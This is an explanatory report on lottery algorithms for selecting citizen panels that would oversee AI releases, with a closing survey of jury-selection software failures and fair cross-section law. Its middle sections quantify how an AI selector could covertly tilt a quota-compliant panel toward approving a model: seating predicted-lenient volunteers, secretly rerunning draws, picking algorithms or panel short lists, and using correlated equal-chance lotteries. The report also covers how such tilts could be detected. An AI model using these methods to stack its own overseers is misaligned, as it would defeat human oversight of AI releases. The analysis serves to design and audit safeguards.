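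If some people are almost certain to be selected for an oversight panel, anyone who wants to bribe or threaten its members can approach them before the draw. Flanigan and colleagues note that an algorithm that keeps the highest chance of selection low makes this less worthwhile, because the person approached may well not be selected. High chances of selection also give people a reason to lie, as described below.

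The Minimax rule makes the highest selection probability as low as possible. In the same pool, that probability is 20 percent. But Minimax sets no minimum. City graduates get two seats on average, and the rule allows all 160 to share them, but it equally allows ten people to have a 20 percent chance each and the other 150 to have none.

Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, proposed a compromise called Goldilocks, which limits both extremes. It chooses the lottery that minimises:

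(highest chance / average chance) + γ × (average chance / lowest chance)

The first term grows when someone's chance of selection is far above average, and the second grows when someone's chance is far below it. γ sets the weight given to low chances. Baharav and Flanigan mainly use γ = 1, which weights both terms equally.

In the example, let *s* be the average number of rural non-graduates on the panel. For *s* between 2 and 10, rural non-graduates have the highest chance of selection, *s*/10, and city graduates have the lowest, *s*/160. The average chance is 0.1. The formula then becomes *s* + 16/*s*, which is smallest at *s* = 4. LEXIMIN corresponds to *s* = 10 and Minimax to *s* = 2.

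The following table gives the average chance in each group under these three rules and under MaxEntropy, a rule that draws every valid panel with equal probability.

| Group | Volunteers | LEXIMIN | Minimax | Goldilocks | MaxEntropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City graduates | 160 | 6.3% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Rural graduates | 140 | 7.1% | 12.9% | 11.4% | 11.0% |
| City non-graduates | 90 | 11.1% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 17.1% |
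| Rural non-graduates | 10 | 100% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 45.7% |

In real pools, raising the lowest chance of selection often conflicts less with limiting the highest. Baharav and Flanigan compared the rules on nine real pools. In seven, Goldilocks came within 10 percent of both the best possible lowest chance and the best possible highest chance. LEXIMIN's highest chance was up to 3.5 times the best possible. In eight of the nine pools, Minimax left at least one person with a chance that was zero or rounded to zero.

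The rule did not change the highest chance of selection in four of the pools, because their quotas forced every algorithm to guarantee someone a seat. Organisers could avoid this only by loosening the quotas or recruiting more volunteers from the scarce group.

### MaxEntropy: every valid panel equally likely

A program can also give every panel that meets the quotas the same probability, without adjusting each person's chance of selection. In principle, people could do this by hand, drawing 40 names from the pool and starting again until a panel met the quotas. De Azevedo and Gölz found this method easy to explain to practitioners and politicians. It also fits Dowlen and Stone's case for lotteries, since the quotas are the only reasons that affect the outcome.

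Redrawing at random until a panel meets its quotas can take too many attempts. With 300 graduates and 100 non-graduates in the pool, a random draw of 40 people has exactly 20 of each about once in 5,000 tries. With tight quotas on half a dozen features, the wait would be impractically long.

The MaxEntropy algorithm of de Azevedo and Gölz gets the same result by counting. It goes through the volunteers in order and keeps a tally, *z*, of how many people with each feature it has chosen so far. Let φ(i, z) be the number of ways to complete a valid panel from that point, using only volunteer *i* and those after. Every such panel either includes volunteer *i* or doesn't, so:

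φ(i, z) = φ(i + 1, z + w(i)) + φ(i + 1, z)

Here w(i) stands for the features of volunteer *i*, which are added to the tally if that person is chosen. The program calculates these counts from the last volunteer back to the first. It then goes through the volunteers from first to last, selecting each with a probability equal to the share of the remaining valid panels that include that person. If a million valid panels are still possible and 100,000 include the next volunteer, that volunteer has a 10 percent chance of being selected. This procedure makes every valid panel equally likely to be drawn.

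The full count would still take far too long for a typical assembly, so the program uses several shortcuts. It groups volunteers with identical features and drops partial panels that can no longer meet the quotas. If it can't count with all the features, it counts with as many as it can, draws panels that meet those features' quotas, and discards any that break the remaining quotas. Discarding them doesn't favour any valid panel, so the draw stays uniform.

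De Azevedo and Gölz tested the program on 86 real pools, mostly from Britain, Canada and Australia, with a limit of 20 minutes for most of them. It drew a valid panel for 78. The other eight pools all had quotas on at least eight features, and most had large panels. For a pool of 404 volunteers and 40 seats, a laptop took about six seconds to count and then drew each panel in under two milliseconds. With 1,727 volunteers and 110 seats, the numbers at Climate Assembly UK, a cloud computer needed about ten minutes to count and another six to draw one panel. LEXIMIN works better with many quotas, and its calculation finished within 15 minutes on 84 of the 86 pools.

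They also compared people's chances in the 47 pools where all four algorithms produced results:

| Measure | Legacy | MaxEntropy | Goldilocks | LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance, average over pools | 2.1% | 3.4% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Lowest chance, median pool | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Highest chance, average over pools | 87.6% | 90.9% | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| Gini coefficient, average over pools | 0.505 | 0.478 | 0.443 | 0.441 |

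MaxEntropy falls between Legacy and the two rules designed for fairness. In the median pool, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had a 0.8 percent chance, so a uniform draw over panels can still nearly exclude someone. Each of the four algorithms also gave at least one volunteer a chance of about 100 percent in at least half the pools.

MaxEntropy did better on features without quotas. De Azevedo and Gölz removed the quotas for one feature at a time, such as age, and measured how often each algorithm would have met them anyway. LEXIMIN and Goldilocks, when computed by column generation, often had no chance of meeting the removed quotas, because none of the panels on their short lists met them. MaxEntropy can draw any valid panel, so it always had some chance. Its panels also contained about a tenth more distinct combinations of features than LEXIMIN's.

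If an oversight panel has no quota on views about AI, MaxEntropy will not correct a pool that leans one way, but it does not arbitrarily limit the draw to a short list of panels. Different short lists can give individuals the same equal chances, so a selector who uses one has some choice over which panels are on it.

A variant called FairMaxEntropy combines the two aims. It takes people's chances of selection from LEXIMIN or Goldilocks and makes the draw as random as possible in every other respect. It kept nearly all of MaxEntropy's advantage in diversity, but it is slow. With LEXIMIN's chances as the target, it produced results within the time limits for only 48 of the 86 pools, and some of those results only partly reached the target.

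### Volunteers who misreport their features

Organisers usually rely on what volunteers write about themselves. Any quota that favours a scarce group gives others a reason to claim they belong to it. In the first example, 300 graduates compete for 20 seats and 100 non-graduates compete for another 20. A graduate who poses as a non-graduate raises her chance of selection from 6.7 percent (20/300) to 19.8 percent (20/101). She would gain this much under any algorithm that meets the quotas and treats people with the same recorded features alike.

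The choice of algorithm matters more when features overlap. Suppose one of the 160 city graduates claims to be a rural non-graduate. Her chance of selection rises from 6 to 97 percent under LEXIMIN, from 3 to 44 percent under MaxEntropy, from 2.5 to 38 percent under Goldilocks, and from about 1 to 20 percent under Minimax.

Baharav and Flanigan recount that Flanigan and other colleagues had earlier shown that LEXIMIN has this weakness in theory and in practice. Someone who guesses which features the algorithm needs to raise the lowest selection chances can raise their own chance to 100 percent by claiming to have them. Flanigan and those colleagues also found that Minimax minimizes the incentive to lie.

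Each mathematical guarantee against misreporting holds only under conditions that real pools may not meet. The proofs for Goldilocks and MaxEntropy both depend on how many volunteers share a "type", meaning they match on every recorded feature.

**Minimax.** De Azevedo and Gölz point out that the original proof covers a simplified problem, in which panels meet the quotas on average over many draws, whereas every real panel has to meet them.

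**Goldilocks.** Baharav and Flanigan assume that liars may act together, know the algorithm and the whole pool, and freely claim any features. Let *n* be the size of the pool, *c* the number of liars and *m* the number of volunteers in the smallest type. Under Goldilocks, the most that lying can add to one liar's chance of selection is proportional to the larger of (√c)/n and 1/(m − c). Under LEXIMIN, the first term is c/n for some pools. If a tenth of the pool lies, c/n stays the same however many people volunteer, while (√c)/n falls to a tenth of its value when the pool grows a hundredfold.

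The proof requires every honest volunteer to appear on at least one valid panel. It also requires *m* to be larger than the panel size, and *c* to be at most *m* minus the panel size. A 40-seat panel would need more than 40 volunteers of every type in the pool. When quotas cover many features, few volunteers match on all of them, so real pools will often fall short. The example fails the condition because it has only ten rural non-graduates.

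De Azevedo and Gölz prove that under MaxEntropy, the gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where *n* is the size of the pool. They assume that organisers could fill a valid panel using only types with at least κn + k members, where *k* is the number of seats and κ is a fixed fraction, and that liars make up a smaller share of the pool than κ. Under these conditions, nobody's chance of selection before any lying can exceed k/(κᵏn).

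This limit is useless for realistic numbers. With 40 seats and κ = 1/2, a value higher than any pool can reach if a valid panel needs two types, the formula gives a figure below 100 percent only when more than 44 trillion people volunteer. The theorem describes what happens as pools grow indefinitely. De Azevedo and Gölz did not test misreporting on their real pools, so there is still no evidence that MaxEntropy resists it at ordinary pool sizes.

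There is some direct evidence that Goldilocks limits what people can gain by lying. Baharav and Flanigan simulated a single liar who, for each feature, claimed whatever value was most under-represented in the pool. In two of the three pools for which they describe results, this liar could gain far less under Goldilocks than under a close relative of LEXIMIN that maximises only the lowest chance of selection. In the third, the quotas forced some people's chances to 100 percent. When they doubled the pool by copying every volunteer, the gain under Goldilocks fell there too, but it stayed as high as before under the other rule.

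Practitioners told Baharav and Flanigan that people who misreport usually seem to act alone. These people tend to say they belong to more marginalised groups, especially where nobody can easily check.

False answers from volunteers complicate balancing an oversight panel with a quota on attitudes to AI, because organisers can't check whether someone really distrusts technology companies the way they can check an address. If few sceptics volunteer, an enthusiast who poses as one gains a better chance of a seat and may also take it from a real sceptic. The panel would then meet its quota but still lean towards approval. Goldilocks or Minimax would reduce the benefit of lying but could not detect it.

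### Where the tools are in use

By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had replaced Legacy with LEXIMIN and used it to select more than 40 panels. Flanigan and colleagues list other users at that time, including the Danish Board of Technology, Nexus in Germany, Particitiz in Belgium, and Cascadia and of by for* in the United States. Organisers can run the algorithm through the Sortition Foundation's open-source program or on the website Panelot, which People Powered's *Panelot random selection algorithm* describes as not-for-profit. Procaccia's 2025 lecture also shows deployments in Canada and France.

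The newer rules are starting to be used too. De Azevedo and Gölz report that organisers have used a version of Goldilocks in actual assemblies. The pair have published the code for MaxEntropy and in April 2026 were preparing to offer it on Panelot. Simpler programs similar to Legacy were still in use in 2024.

All of these algorithms are fixed optimisation programs, not learned models. They use only the volunteer features on the form, so an AI system that ran one unaltered could not use the draw to favour lenient overseers.

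An AI system would have more influence if it could also choose which selection algorithm to run. In the example with overlapping quotas, the panel has ten rural non-graduates under LEXIMIN and an average of two under Minimax, and both algorithms satisfy every quota. If rural non-graduates thought differently about AI from the other volunteers, a selector that had seen the pool could pick whichever algorithm favored the views it preferred.

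## How far a selector can tilt a panel that meets every quota

A panel can meet every demographic quota and still misrepresent people's opinions. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this problem using a survey of 1,151 people in the United Kingdom. Respondents gave their demographic details, the party they supported and how concerned they were about climate change. The researchers then treated the respondents as a pool and drew 250 panels of 40 people with each of four methods.

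The first method was a plain lottery. The second used quotas on gender, age, type of area, ethnicity, disability, education and region. The third added a quota on party, and the fourth added one on climate concern itself. Each quota allowed one seat more or less than the pool's proportions would give. The researchers used LEXIMIN to select the panels with quotas.

They compared each panel with the pool using the total variation distance:

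distance = ½ × the sum, over the four levels of concern, of |share of panel − share of pool|

The distance is 0 when the panel and the pool match. Multiplying it by 40 gives the number of members organisers would have to replace with people at a different level of concern for the panel to match the pool. In the pool, 37.8 percent were very concerned, 43.5 percent fairly, 14.9 percent not very and 3.7 percent not at all. A panel with 20, 14, 5 and 1 members at those levels has a distance of 0.122, or about five seats.

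| Quotas | Mean distance | Mean in seats | Range covering the middle 90% of panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0939 | 3.8 | 0.031 to 0.172 |
| Seven demographic features | 0.0945 | 3.8 | 0.028 to 0.185 |
| Demographics and party | 0.0910 | 3.6 | 0.037 to 0.165 |
| Demographics, party and climate concern | 0.0353 | 1.4 | 0.015 to 0.060 |

Demographic quotas made the panels no more representative on climate concern than a plain lottery. Adding a party quota barely helped, and with 250 panels per method, the small differences between the first three rows could easily be due to chance. Only a quota on concern itself clearly reduced the average error, by about 62 percent compared with the plain lottery.

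A selector can meet a quota on party and still tilt the panel on climate concern, even though party and concern are related. About 69 percent of Green supporters in the pool were very concerned, against 15 percent of Reform UK supporters. But Labour supporters, the largest group, split almost evenly between "very" and "fairly" concerned, so the selector can fill the Labour places with either.

The strength of the association between party and concern also explains the result. Kalayci and colleagues found a Cramér's V of 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1. Squaring this gives a rough estimate that party accounts for 7 percent of the variation in concern. Balancing a panel on party therefore removes only about 7 percent of the random variation, which reduces the typical error by 3 or 4 percent.

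Kalayci and colleagues repeated the test with panels of 20 to 80 people, tighter and looser quotas, and a different way of generating panels. Demographic and party quotas still gave no consistent improvement. The exact figures apply only to this pool of online survey respondents, and views on AI may be more or less closely tied to demographics than views on climate change.

The same survey suggests that the public would care about the omission. Respondents repeatedly chose which of two invented people would better represent them on an assembly. They were generally less likely to choose someone who differed from them in party or climate concern than someone who differed in any demographic feature.

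### Choosing the most lenient tenth

Nobody in that experiment was trying to influence the panels, so the panels' errors came from chance and could go in either direction. A selector who picks the members could push the panel consistently one way. The invented example of 400 volunteers and 40 seats shows how far. Half the volunteers are inclined to approve the release of a new AI model, and approval needs 21 votes.

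Suppose the selector predicts how lenient each volunteer is, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with real leniency, on a scale where 0 is worthless and 1 is perfect. With predictions this poor, the selector would guess a volunteer's vote correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

The selector then seats the 40 people it predicts to be most lenient. Plant and animal breeders do a similar calculation when they choose which individuals to breed from. They use a quantity called selection intensity, which Excellence in Breeding, a source of training material for breeders, defines as the selected group's average distance from the population mean, in standard deviations. A table in Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix* gives 1.755 for the top 10 percent. Since the predictions are imperfect, only part of that advantage carries over to real leniency:

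1.755 × 0.3 ≈ 0.53 standard deviations

The average volunteer is on the borderline between approving and opposing, so the average panel member is now 0.53 standard deviations on the approving side. To turn this into votes, the selector can use a method that Taylor and Russell published in 1939 for employers choosing among job applicants. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to a statistics package, gives the formula, which in this case becomes:

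share of members who approve = P(in the top tenth and approves) / P(in the top tenth) ≈ 0.071 / 0.10 = 71 percent

On average, about 28 of the 40 members would approve, and the chance of at least 21 votes for approval rises from about 43 percent in a plain lottery to more than 99 percent. A selector whose predictions are wrong four times in ten can therefore make approval nearly certain, because it needs only 40 people and can ignore everyone whose views are harder to guess.

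The selector has less influence if the rules limit each person's chance of selection. If nobody's chance may exceed 20 percent, which is twice the average, the selector has to give at least 200 people a chance of a seat. It can raise expected approval the most, to about 60 percent, by giving the half it predicts to be more lenient a 20 percent chance each and the other half none. If everyone must also have at least a 5 percent chance, expected approval falls to about 57 percent.

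The following table repeats the calculation for other correlations.

| Correlation of predictions with leniency | Approval, top tenth seated | Chance of 21 votes | Approval, 20% limit | Chance of 21 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 77% | 53% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 95% | 56% | 74% |
| 0.3 | 71% | over 99% | 60% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 84% | over 99% | 67% | 98% |

These figures assume that predictions and leniency follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. The guide to the Taylor-Russell method warns that this assumption may not fit real data. The figures also assume that members vote according to their initial leanings. If hearing evidence changes many members' minds, a selector's predictions will correlate less with the final vote.

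### How well a model can predict people's views

A correlation of 0.3 is somewhat higher than language models have typically achieved. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of real people by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers correlated with the people's answers at 0.20 on average. When the model received only 14 demographic facts about each person, the correlation was 0.145. The best set-up they tried reached 0.23.

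This correlation matters more to a selector than the accuracy of each prediction, because a selector only needs to put people in the right order. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people rate themselves 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale, and their twins answer 3 and 5. Both twins' answers are wrong, but they rank the two people correctly.

At a correlation of 0.2, seating the top tenth would give 64 percent approval and a 95 percent chance of a majority. But organisers of an assembly rarely have anything like 500 answers from each volunteer. With less information, prediction can fail almost completely. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, gave two small language models up to 20 background details about survey respondents in 30 European countries. The models' answers to 42 questions had almost no relationship to the respondents'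 own answers.

Neither study measured how well a model could predict votes on an AI release. Peng and colleagues found higher correlations for questions about people's dealings with technology and lower ones for politics, and such a vote involves both. The models in the two studies were older or smaller than the best now available. A selector that interviewed the volunteers, or saw their answers to a direct question about AI, might reach a correlation well above 0.3.

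### How much quotas narrow the choice

A selector can tilt a panel almost as far with quotas as without them. In the earlier version of the example, the quotas give 14 seats to the pool's 240 graduates and 26 to its 160 non-graduates. To maximize approval, the selector has to take the 14 graduates and 26 non-graduates predicted to be most lenient. If the predictions work equally well in both groups, and education is unrelated to leniency, expected approval is 70 percent, compared with 71 percent without quotas.

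Much finer quotas would not change this greatly. Suppose the organisers divide the pool into 40 groups of ten people who match on every recorded feature, and give each group one seat. The selector can still choose whoever it predicts will be most lenient in each group. With the same correlation of 0.3 within the groups, expected approval is about 68 percent.

Quotas can be very effective at limiting tilt when the selector's predictions rely on the same features as the quotas. Suppose a model scores each volunteer by adding points for age, education and region, and every quota fixes an exact number of seats. Every panel that meets the quotas then has the same number of people in each age group, education level and region. The total score is therefore always the same, and the selector gains nothing by choosing one panel over another. To tilt the panel, it needs information that the quotas don't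 cover, or has to exploit combinations of features, such as young people without degrees. Quotas that allow a range of seats also leave it a little room.

Quotas constrain demographics, so purely demographic predictions are less dangerous than their correlation suggests. Information from an interview or a person's writing would be more useful to a selector, because ordinary quotas would not constrain most of it.

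A selector that has to use an honest lottery may still influence the result by secretly rerunning it and keeping the panel with the highest predicted leniency. With predictions that correlate at 0.3, expected approval would be about 53 percent for the best of ten draws and about 56 percent for the best of 1,000. Rerunning the lottery has much less effect than choosing members directly, because the average leniency of a 40-person panel varies little from draw to draw. Even so, 1,000 draws would raise the chance of at least 21 votes to approve to about 72 percent, and fast lottery software could complete them in seconds.

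### Equal chances, different panels

Giving every volunteer the same chance of selection rules out seating only the most lenient tenth. It also fixes the average result. If p(i) is volunteer *i*'s chance of selection, then:

expected number of approvers on the panel = the sum of p(i) over all volunteers who would approve

If the pool has 200 approvers and each has a 10 percent chance of selection, the average number selected is always 20. But individual chances don't determine which people are selected together, so the make-up of any particular panel can vary.

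In an extreme case, the selector knows everyone's views and tosses a coin. On heads it seats 40 of the 200 approvers at random, and on tails 40 of the 200 opponents. Everyone's chance of serving is ½ × 40/200, or 10 percent, the same as in a plain lottery. If approval requires a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes, the coin toss raises the chance of approval from about 2 percent to 50 percent.

A less obvious arrangement works better when 21 votes are enough. In 20 draws out of 21, on average, the lottery seats 21 approvers and 19 opponents, and in the other it seats 40 opponents. Each approver's chance of a seat is (20/21) × (21/200), again 10 percent, and each opponent's is the same. But the release now passes 95 percent of the time, with a panel that looks evenly balanced. No lottery with equal chances can do better, because seating at least 21 approvers more often would raise the average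 number of approvers above 20.

| Lottery | Each person's chance | Average approvers | Chance of 21 votes | Chance of 27 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain draw | 10% | 20 | 43% | 2% |
| Coin toss between 40 approvers and 40 opponents | 10% | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 21 approvers and 19 opponents, or rarely 40 opponents | 10% | 20 | 95% | 0% |
| 27 approvers and 13 opponents, or sometimes 40 opponents | 10% | 20 | 74% | 74% |

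If both camps include enough people from each demographic group, all these panels could also meet the quotas.

These examples assume the selector knows people's views perfectly. A selector with weak predictions could tilt the panel much less. Suppose it ranks the 400 volunteers by predicted leniency, divides the list into ten panels of 40 and draws one panel at random. Everyone again has a 10 percent chance of being chosen. If the correlation between predicted and actual leniency is 0.3, the chance of 27 votes rises from about 2 percent to about 13 percent, mostly because of the panel predicted to be most lenient.

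The climate experiment also produced unbalanced panels from equal chances of selection, without any manipulation. LEXIMIN gave all 1,151 people in the pool the same chance, about 3.5 percent, under every set of quotas, so the panels matched the pool's climate concern when averaged over all possible draws. But without a quota on concern, a typical panel still differed from the pool by almost four seats.

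Real selection software leaves some room for this kind of arrangement, because the usual programs for LEXIMIN and Goldilocks draw the panel from a short list of panels, and many such lists are possible. De Azevedo and Gölz point out that details of the software determine which list it uses, and that a short list can make some volunteers' selection depend very strongly on whether others are selected. There is no evidence that anyone has exploited this, but someone who knew the volunteers' views could choose a list that favoured one side without changing any volunteer's published chance of selection.

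MaxEntropy, which makes every valid panel equally likely, closes this gap. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that it satisfies "higher-order equal treatment of equals", meaning that if two volunteers have the same recorded features, swapping them in every panel leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Each is therefore equally likely to serve alongside any third person. Suppose an approver and an opponent are both rural graduates of the same age. Under the coin toss, the approver serves only with other approvers, so swapping the two would change the probabilities, which can't happen under MaxEntropy. MaxEntropy can still produce a lopsided panel by chance, but a selector can't arrange for people with the same hidden view to serve together.

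### When a tilt would show

A tilted panel can meet the same quotas as a fair one, so organisers can detect the tilt only if they know what both the volunteers and the panel members think.

Suppose all 400 volunteers honestly answer a survey about the release before the panel first meets, and half approve. A plain lottery would put 27 or more approvers on the 40-person panel less than 2 percent of the time, so a panel with that many would be good reason to investigate. If a selector with a correlation of 0.3 seated the tenth it rated most lenient, the panel would have at least 27 approvers about three times in four.

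A smaller tilt is much harder to detect. With the 20 percent limit on individual chances, the same selector would seat about 24 approvers on average. A plain lottery seats at least 24 about one time in eight, so one panel would be weak evidence of a tilt. Organisers would need to survey about five such panels to meet the usual statistical standard, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. They would need about 20 panels if the tilt were five percentage points instead of ten. A developer that convened one panel a year could release many models before there were enough panels to survey.

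If the selector has to disclose each volunteer's chance of selection, organisers can detect a tilt before anyone draws a name, instead of waiting for repeated draws. They can combine those chances with the survey of the pool to calculate the expected number of approvers. In the example with the 20 percent limit, they would get 24 instead of 20.

This check would miss the lotteries that give everyone an equal chance, since their expected number of approvers is exactly 20. The coin toss would be obvious at the first draw, because all 40 panel members would agree. The lottery that usually seats 21 approvers and 19 opponents would be much harder to spot, because each panel would look normal and the average over many draws would be correct. Organisers might eventually notice that the number of approvers varied far less than in a plain lottery. They could find the problem sooner by comparing the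 full list of possible panels, and the probability of each, with the survey.

If organisers survey panel members after the evidence and discussion, they can't separate a tilt in selection from the effect of the discussion. But if they survey volunteers before the draw and the selector sees the answers, it no longer needs to guess who is lenient.

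## What jury selection shows about bias and verdicts

Courts have chosen panels of ordinary citizens for centuries, and people who lose a case have good reason to look for faults in how the jury was chosen. Their challenges, and the research on jury composition, give some idea of how selection goes wrong and how much it can change a decision.

Juries differ from oversight panels in important ways. A jury decides the facts of a single case by a standard of proof that the judge explains, while a panel judging an AI model would have to weigh uncertain risks and might hear from the same developer every year. Lawyers for both sides help choose jurors, but a panel might be selected with no opposing side involved. Self-selection also matters less for juries because attendance is compulsory, although many people ignore the summons.

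### Software that left people off the list

American courts usually start jury selection with a list of voters or licensed drivers. A program draws names at random, and the court summons the people who qualify. Those who report for a particular trial are called the venire, and the jury comes from this group. In Connecticut, Michigan and Indiana, software faults removed large groups of residents from the pool of potential jurors before anyone came to court.

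The Hartford division of Connecticut's federal court covered 84 towns. By the summer of 1992, its clerk had sent juror questionnaires to 4,631 people from a list of about 68,000. In *United States v. Osorio* (1992), the court found that none had gone to anyone in Hartford or New Britain, the division's two largest cities. The two cities had a sixth of the division's population but about two-thirds of its Black and Hispanic adults.

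The gap was discovered because the defendant Luis Colon Osorio challenged the grand jury that indicted him, and the court let both sides inspect the questionnaires. The computer specialist who maintained the list testified that Hartford was missing by chance. But the computer held about 5,500 Hartford names, and the odds of drawing none were less than 1 in 10¹⁷⁴. The judge dismissed the indictment.

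Court staff found the cause about a month later. The New York Times reported in *Court Computer Says All Hartford Is Dead* (1992) that the city's name was in the wrong place on the computer records, which had kept its residents out of grand jury pools for three years. The program had read the "d" in "Hartford" as a code for "deceased". New Britain's residents were missing because their names had never reached the computer, and nobody has explained why.

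The first attempt to fix the problem also failed, because staff corrected the list but kept using a pool of jurors drawn from the old one. In September 1993, the clerk summoned 100 people for the trial of Gary Jackman, who was accused of bank robbery. She took 78 from the old pool and 22 from the new list. Of the 74 who came to court, one was Hispanic and none was Black. The trial judge thought the problem was over because six people from the two missing cities were present. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *United States v. Jackman* (1995) and reversed the conviction.

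The court stopped using the old pool on October 1, 1993, more than a year after the *Osorio* ruling. An oversight panel that replaces its members gradually could have the same problem, because people chosen by a faulty procedure would stay on after the organisers fixed the procedure.

In 2001 Kent County, Michigan, which includes Grand Rapids, replaced a vendor's jury software with its own to save money. One setting should have been the number of people in the state's file of drivers and identity-card holders, about 454,000, but it was 118,169, so the program drew at random from roughly the first quarter of the file. Much of the file was in order of postal code, and the lowest codes were outside the Grand Rapids area. One postal code's share of the people drawn fell from an average of 8.6 percent to 2.1 percent.

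The fault lasted from June 2001 to August 2002, according to the Michigan Supreme Court in *People v. Bryant* (2012). A statistician estimated that Black residents received 163 of the 3,898 summonses sent in the first three months of 2002, when their share of the adult population would have given them 322. Wayne Bentley, a high school teacher on the county's jury commission, uncovered the problem by studying minority representation on juries, according to the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, in *Garcia-Dorantes v. Warren* (2015).

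A single venire would not have exposed the bias in *Bryant*. The 45 people called for the defendant's trial included one Black person, but an unbiased draw would produce one or none in about one in ten venires of that size. After looking at all the summonses for three months, the statistician concluded that there was essentially no chance of the shortfall of Black people among them without bias.

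**Allen County, Indiana.** A program designed in 1980 combined several small flaws, which the Indiana Supreme Court described in *Azania v. State* (2002):

1. The program divided the voters in each township into groups and picked one person from each. It rounded the group size down, so it picked too many people. For 20 jurors from 110 voters, the correct group size is 5.5, but the program used groups of five and picked 22.
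2. It then gave the people on the list random numbers, which they needed to be called, but stopped after 10,000 people.
3. The townships were in alphabetical order, so everyone beyond the first 10,000 came from Wayne Township.

For 15 years the county asked for 10,000 names a year, and the program dropped only about 500. In 1996 the county asked for 14,000. The program selected 14,364 people and dropped 4,364 of them, including 87 percent of those it had picked from Wayne Township, where three-quarters of the county's Black adults lived. The program already had these flaws, but their effect grew when the court needed more jurors.

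That year, a jury from this pool recommended death for Zolo Agona Azania, who had been convicted of murdering a police officer. He had objected to the pool before the hearing, without success. The judge later learned of the programming problems but did not tell him. The Indiana Supreme Court knew of no rule that required a judge to notify a defendant whose case had closed. It vacated the death sentence but left the conviction in place, and said it would not have reversed an ordinary case on these grounds. Two justices dissented, and one objected that the court was setting aside the judgment over "a computer glitch".

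There is no evidence that anyone intended these exclusions. All three programs were fixed software, and an AI system running them faithfully would have left out the same people. The mathematical guarantees for selection algorithms would not have prevented the exclusions, because they apply only to people in the pool.

The Appeal's *Eradicating bias from jury selection is only half the battle* describes a jury database in East Baton Rouge Parish, Louisiana, that had not updated properly since 2011. More than 150,000 people may have been missing from it, including thousands born after June 2, 1993. A law student working for the defence in a death penalty case noticed that nobody in the jury pool seemed very young.

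Courts could spot such gaps sooner if they recorded who reports for service. CT Mirror reports that only 19 states collect data on jurors' race and ethnicity. In Connecticut's first public figures, which cover more than 44,000 people between November 2023 and May 2024, Hispanic residents made up over 17 percent of the eligible population in the Hartford judicial district but only about 10 percent of those who reported. The state had already begun sending extra summonses to its largest cities.

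### The fair cross-section test

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution entitles criminal defendants to a jury drawn from a fair cross-section of the community. In *Duren v. Missouri* (1979), the US Supreme Court set out what a defendant must show:

1. The group left out is "distinctive" in the community.
2. Its share of the people called for jury service is not "fair and reasonable" compared with its share of the community.
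3. The selection process itself causes the shortfall, which the court called "systematic exclusion".

The defendant does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. Even if all three conditions are met, the government can win by showing that an important public interest justifies the practice. Missouri had excused any woman who asked from jury service, and women made up 54 percent of the local population but only 14.5 percent of venires.

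The test applies to the selection process, so a representative result does not make an unfair process acceptable. Osorio's grand jury venire of 50 people included two Hispanic members and one Black member, so the government argued that he had suffered no harm. The Connecticut court rejected this "no harm, no foul" rule because a lucky draw would not make the public trust the system that produced it.

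Courts mainly use two measures of a shortfall. Absolute disparity is the group's share of the community minus its share of the pool. Comparative disparity is that difference divided by the group's share of the community. In *Bryant*, Black residents were 8.25 percent of the jury-age population and received 4.17 percent of the summonses:

absolute disparity = 8.25 − 4.17 = 4.08 percentage points

comparative disparity = 4.08 / 8.25 ≈ 49 percent

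The second figure means that a Black resident's chance of receiving a summons was about half what it should have been.

Similar disparities have led to different rulings.

| Case | Group | Share of community | Share of pool | Absolute disparity (points) | Comparative disparity | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Duren* (1979) | Women | 54% | 14.5% | 39.5 | 73% | Succeeded |
| *Osorio* (1992) | Black | 6.3% | 3.1% | 3.3 | 51% | Succeeded |
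| *Osorio* (1992) | Hispanic | 5.1% | 0.8% | 4.3 | 85% | Succeeded |
| *Jackman* (1995) | Black | 6.3% | 3.8% | 2.5 | 40% | Succeeded |
| *Azania* (2002) | Black | 8.5% | 4.4% | 4.1 | 48% | Succeeded, under state law |
| *Bryant* (2012) | Black | 8.3% | 4.2% | 4.1 | 49% | Failed |
| *Garcia-Dorantes* (2015) | Black | 8.2% | 4.8% | 3.5 | 42% | Succeeded |

*Bryant* and *Garcia-Dorantes* arose from the same fault in Kent County, and the defendant with the larger estimated disparity lost. The Sixth Circuit relied on comparative disparity because it considered absolute disparity of little use for a small group. The Michigan court insisted on weighing every test. It noted that courts have generally required an absolute disparity above 10 points, but acknowledged that the county could have excluded every Black resident without reaching that figure.

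The Michigan court also compared the chances of a jury with no Black members. For 12 people drawn at random, the chance is 36 percent (0.9175¹²) if the pool matches the community and 60 percent (0.9583¹²) with the pool the faulty program produced. The court decided that an increase of up to 50 percentage points was acceptable. By that standard, a county could leave out any group smaller than about 5.6 percent of the population entirely, because even with the group included, more than half of randomly drawn juries would have no members from it. Justice Marilyn Kelly objected in her dissent that no court in the country had accepted this test.

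The courts in the Connecticut cases gave more weight to the cause of the shortfall. They were less willing to tolerate a small disparity caused by an avoidable error than one caused by ordinary use of voter lists. The dissenting judge in *Jackman* replied that a clerk's mistake does not make a jury pool any less representative, and that retrials are costly.

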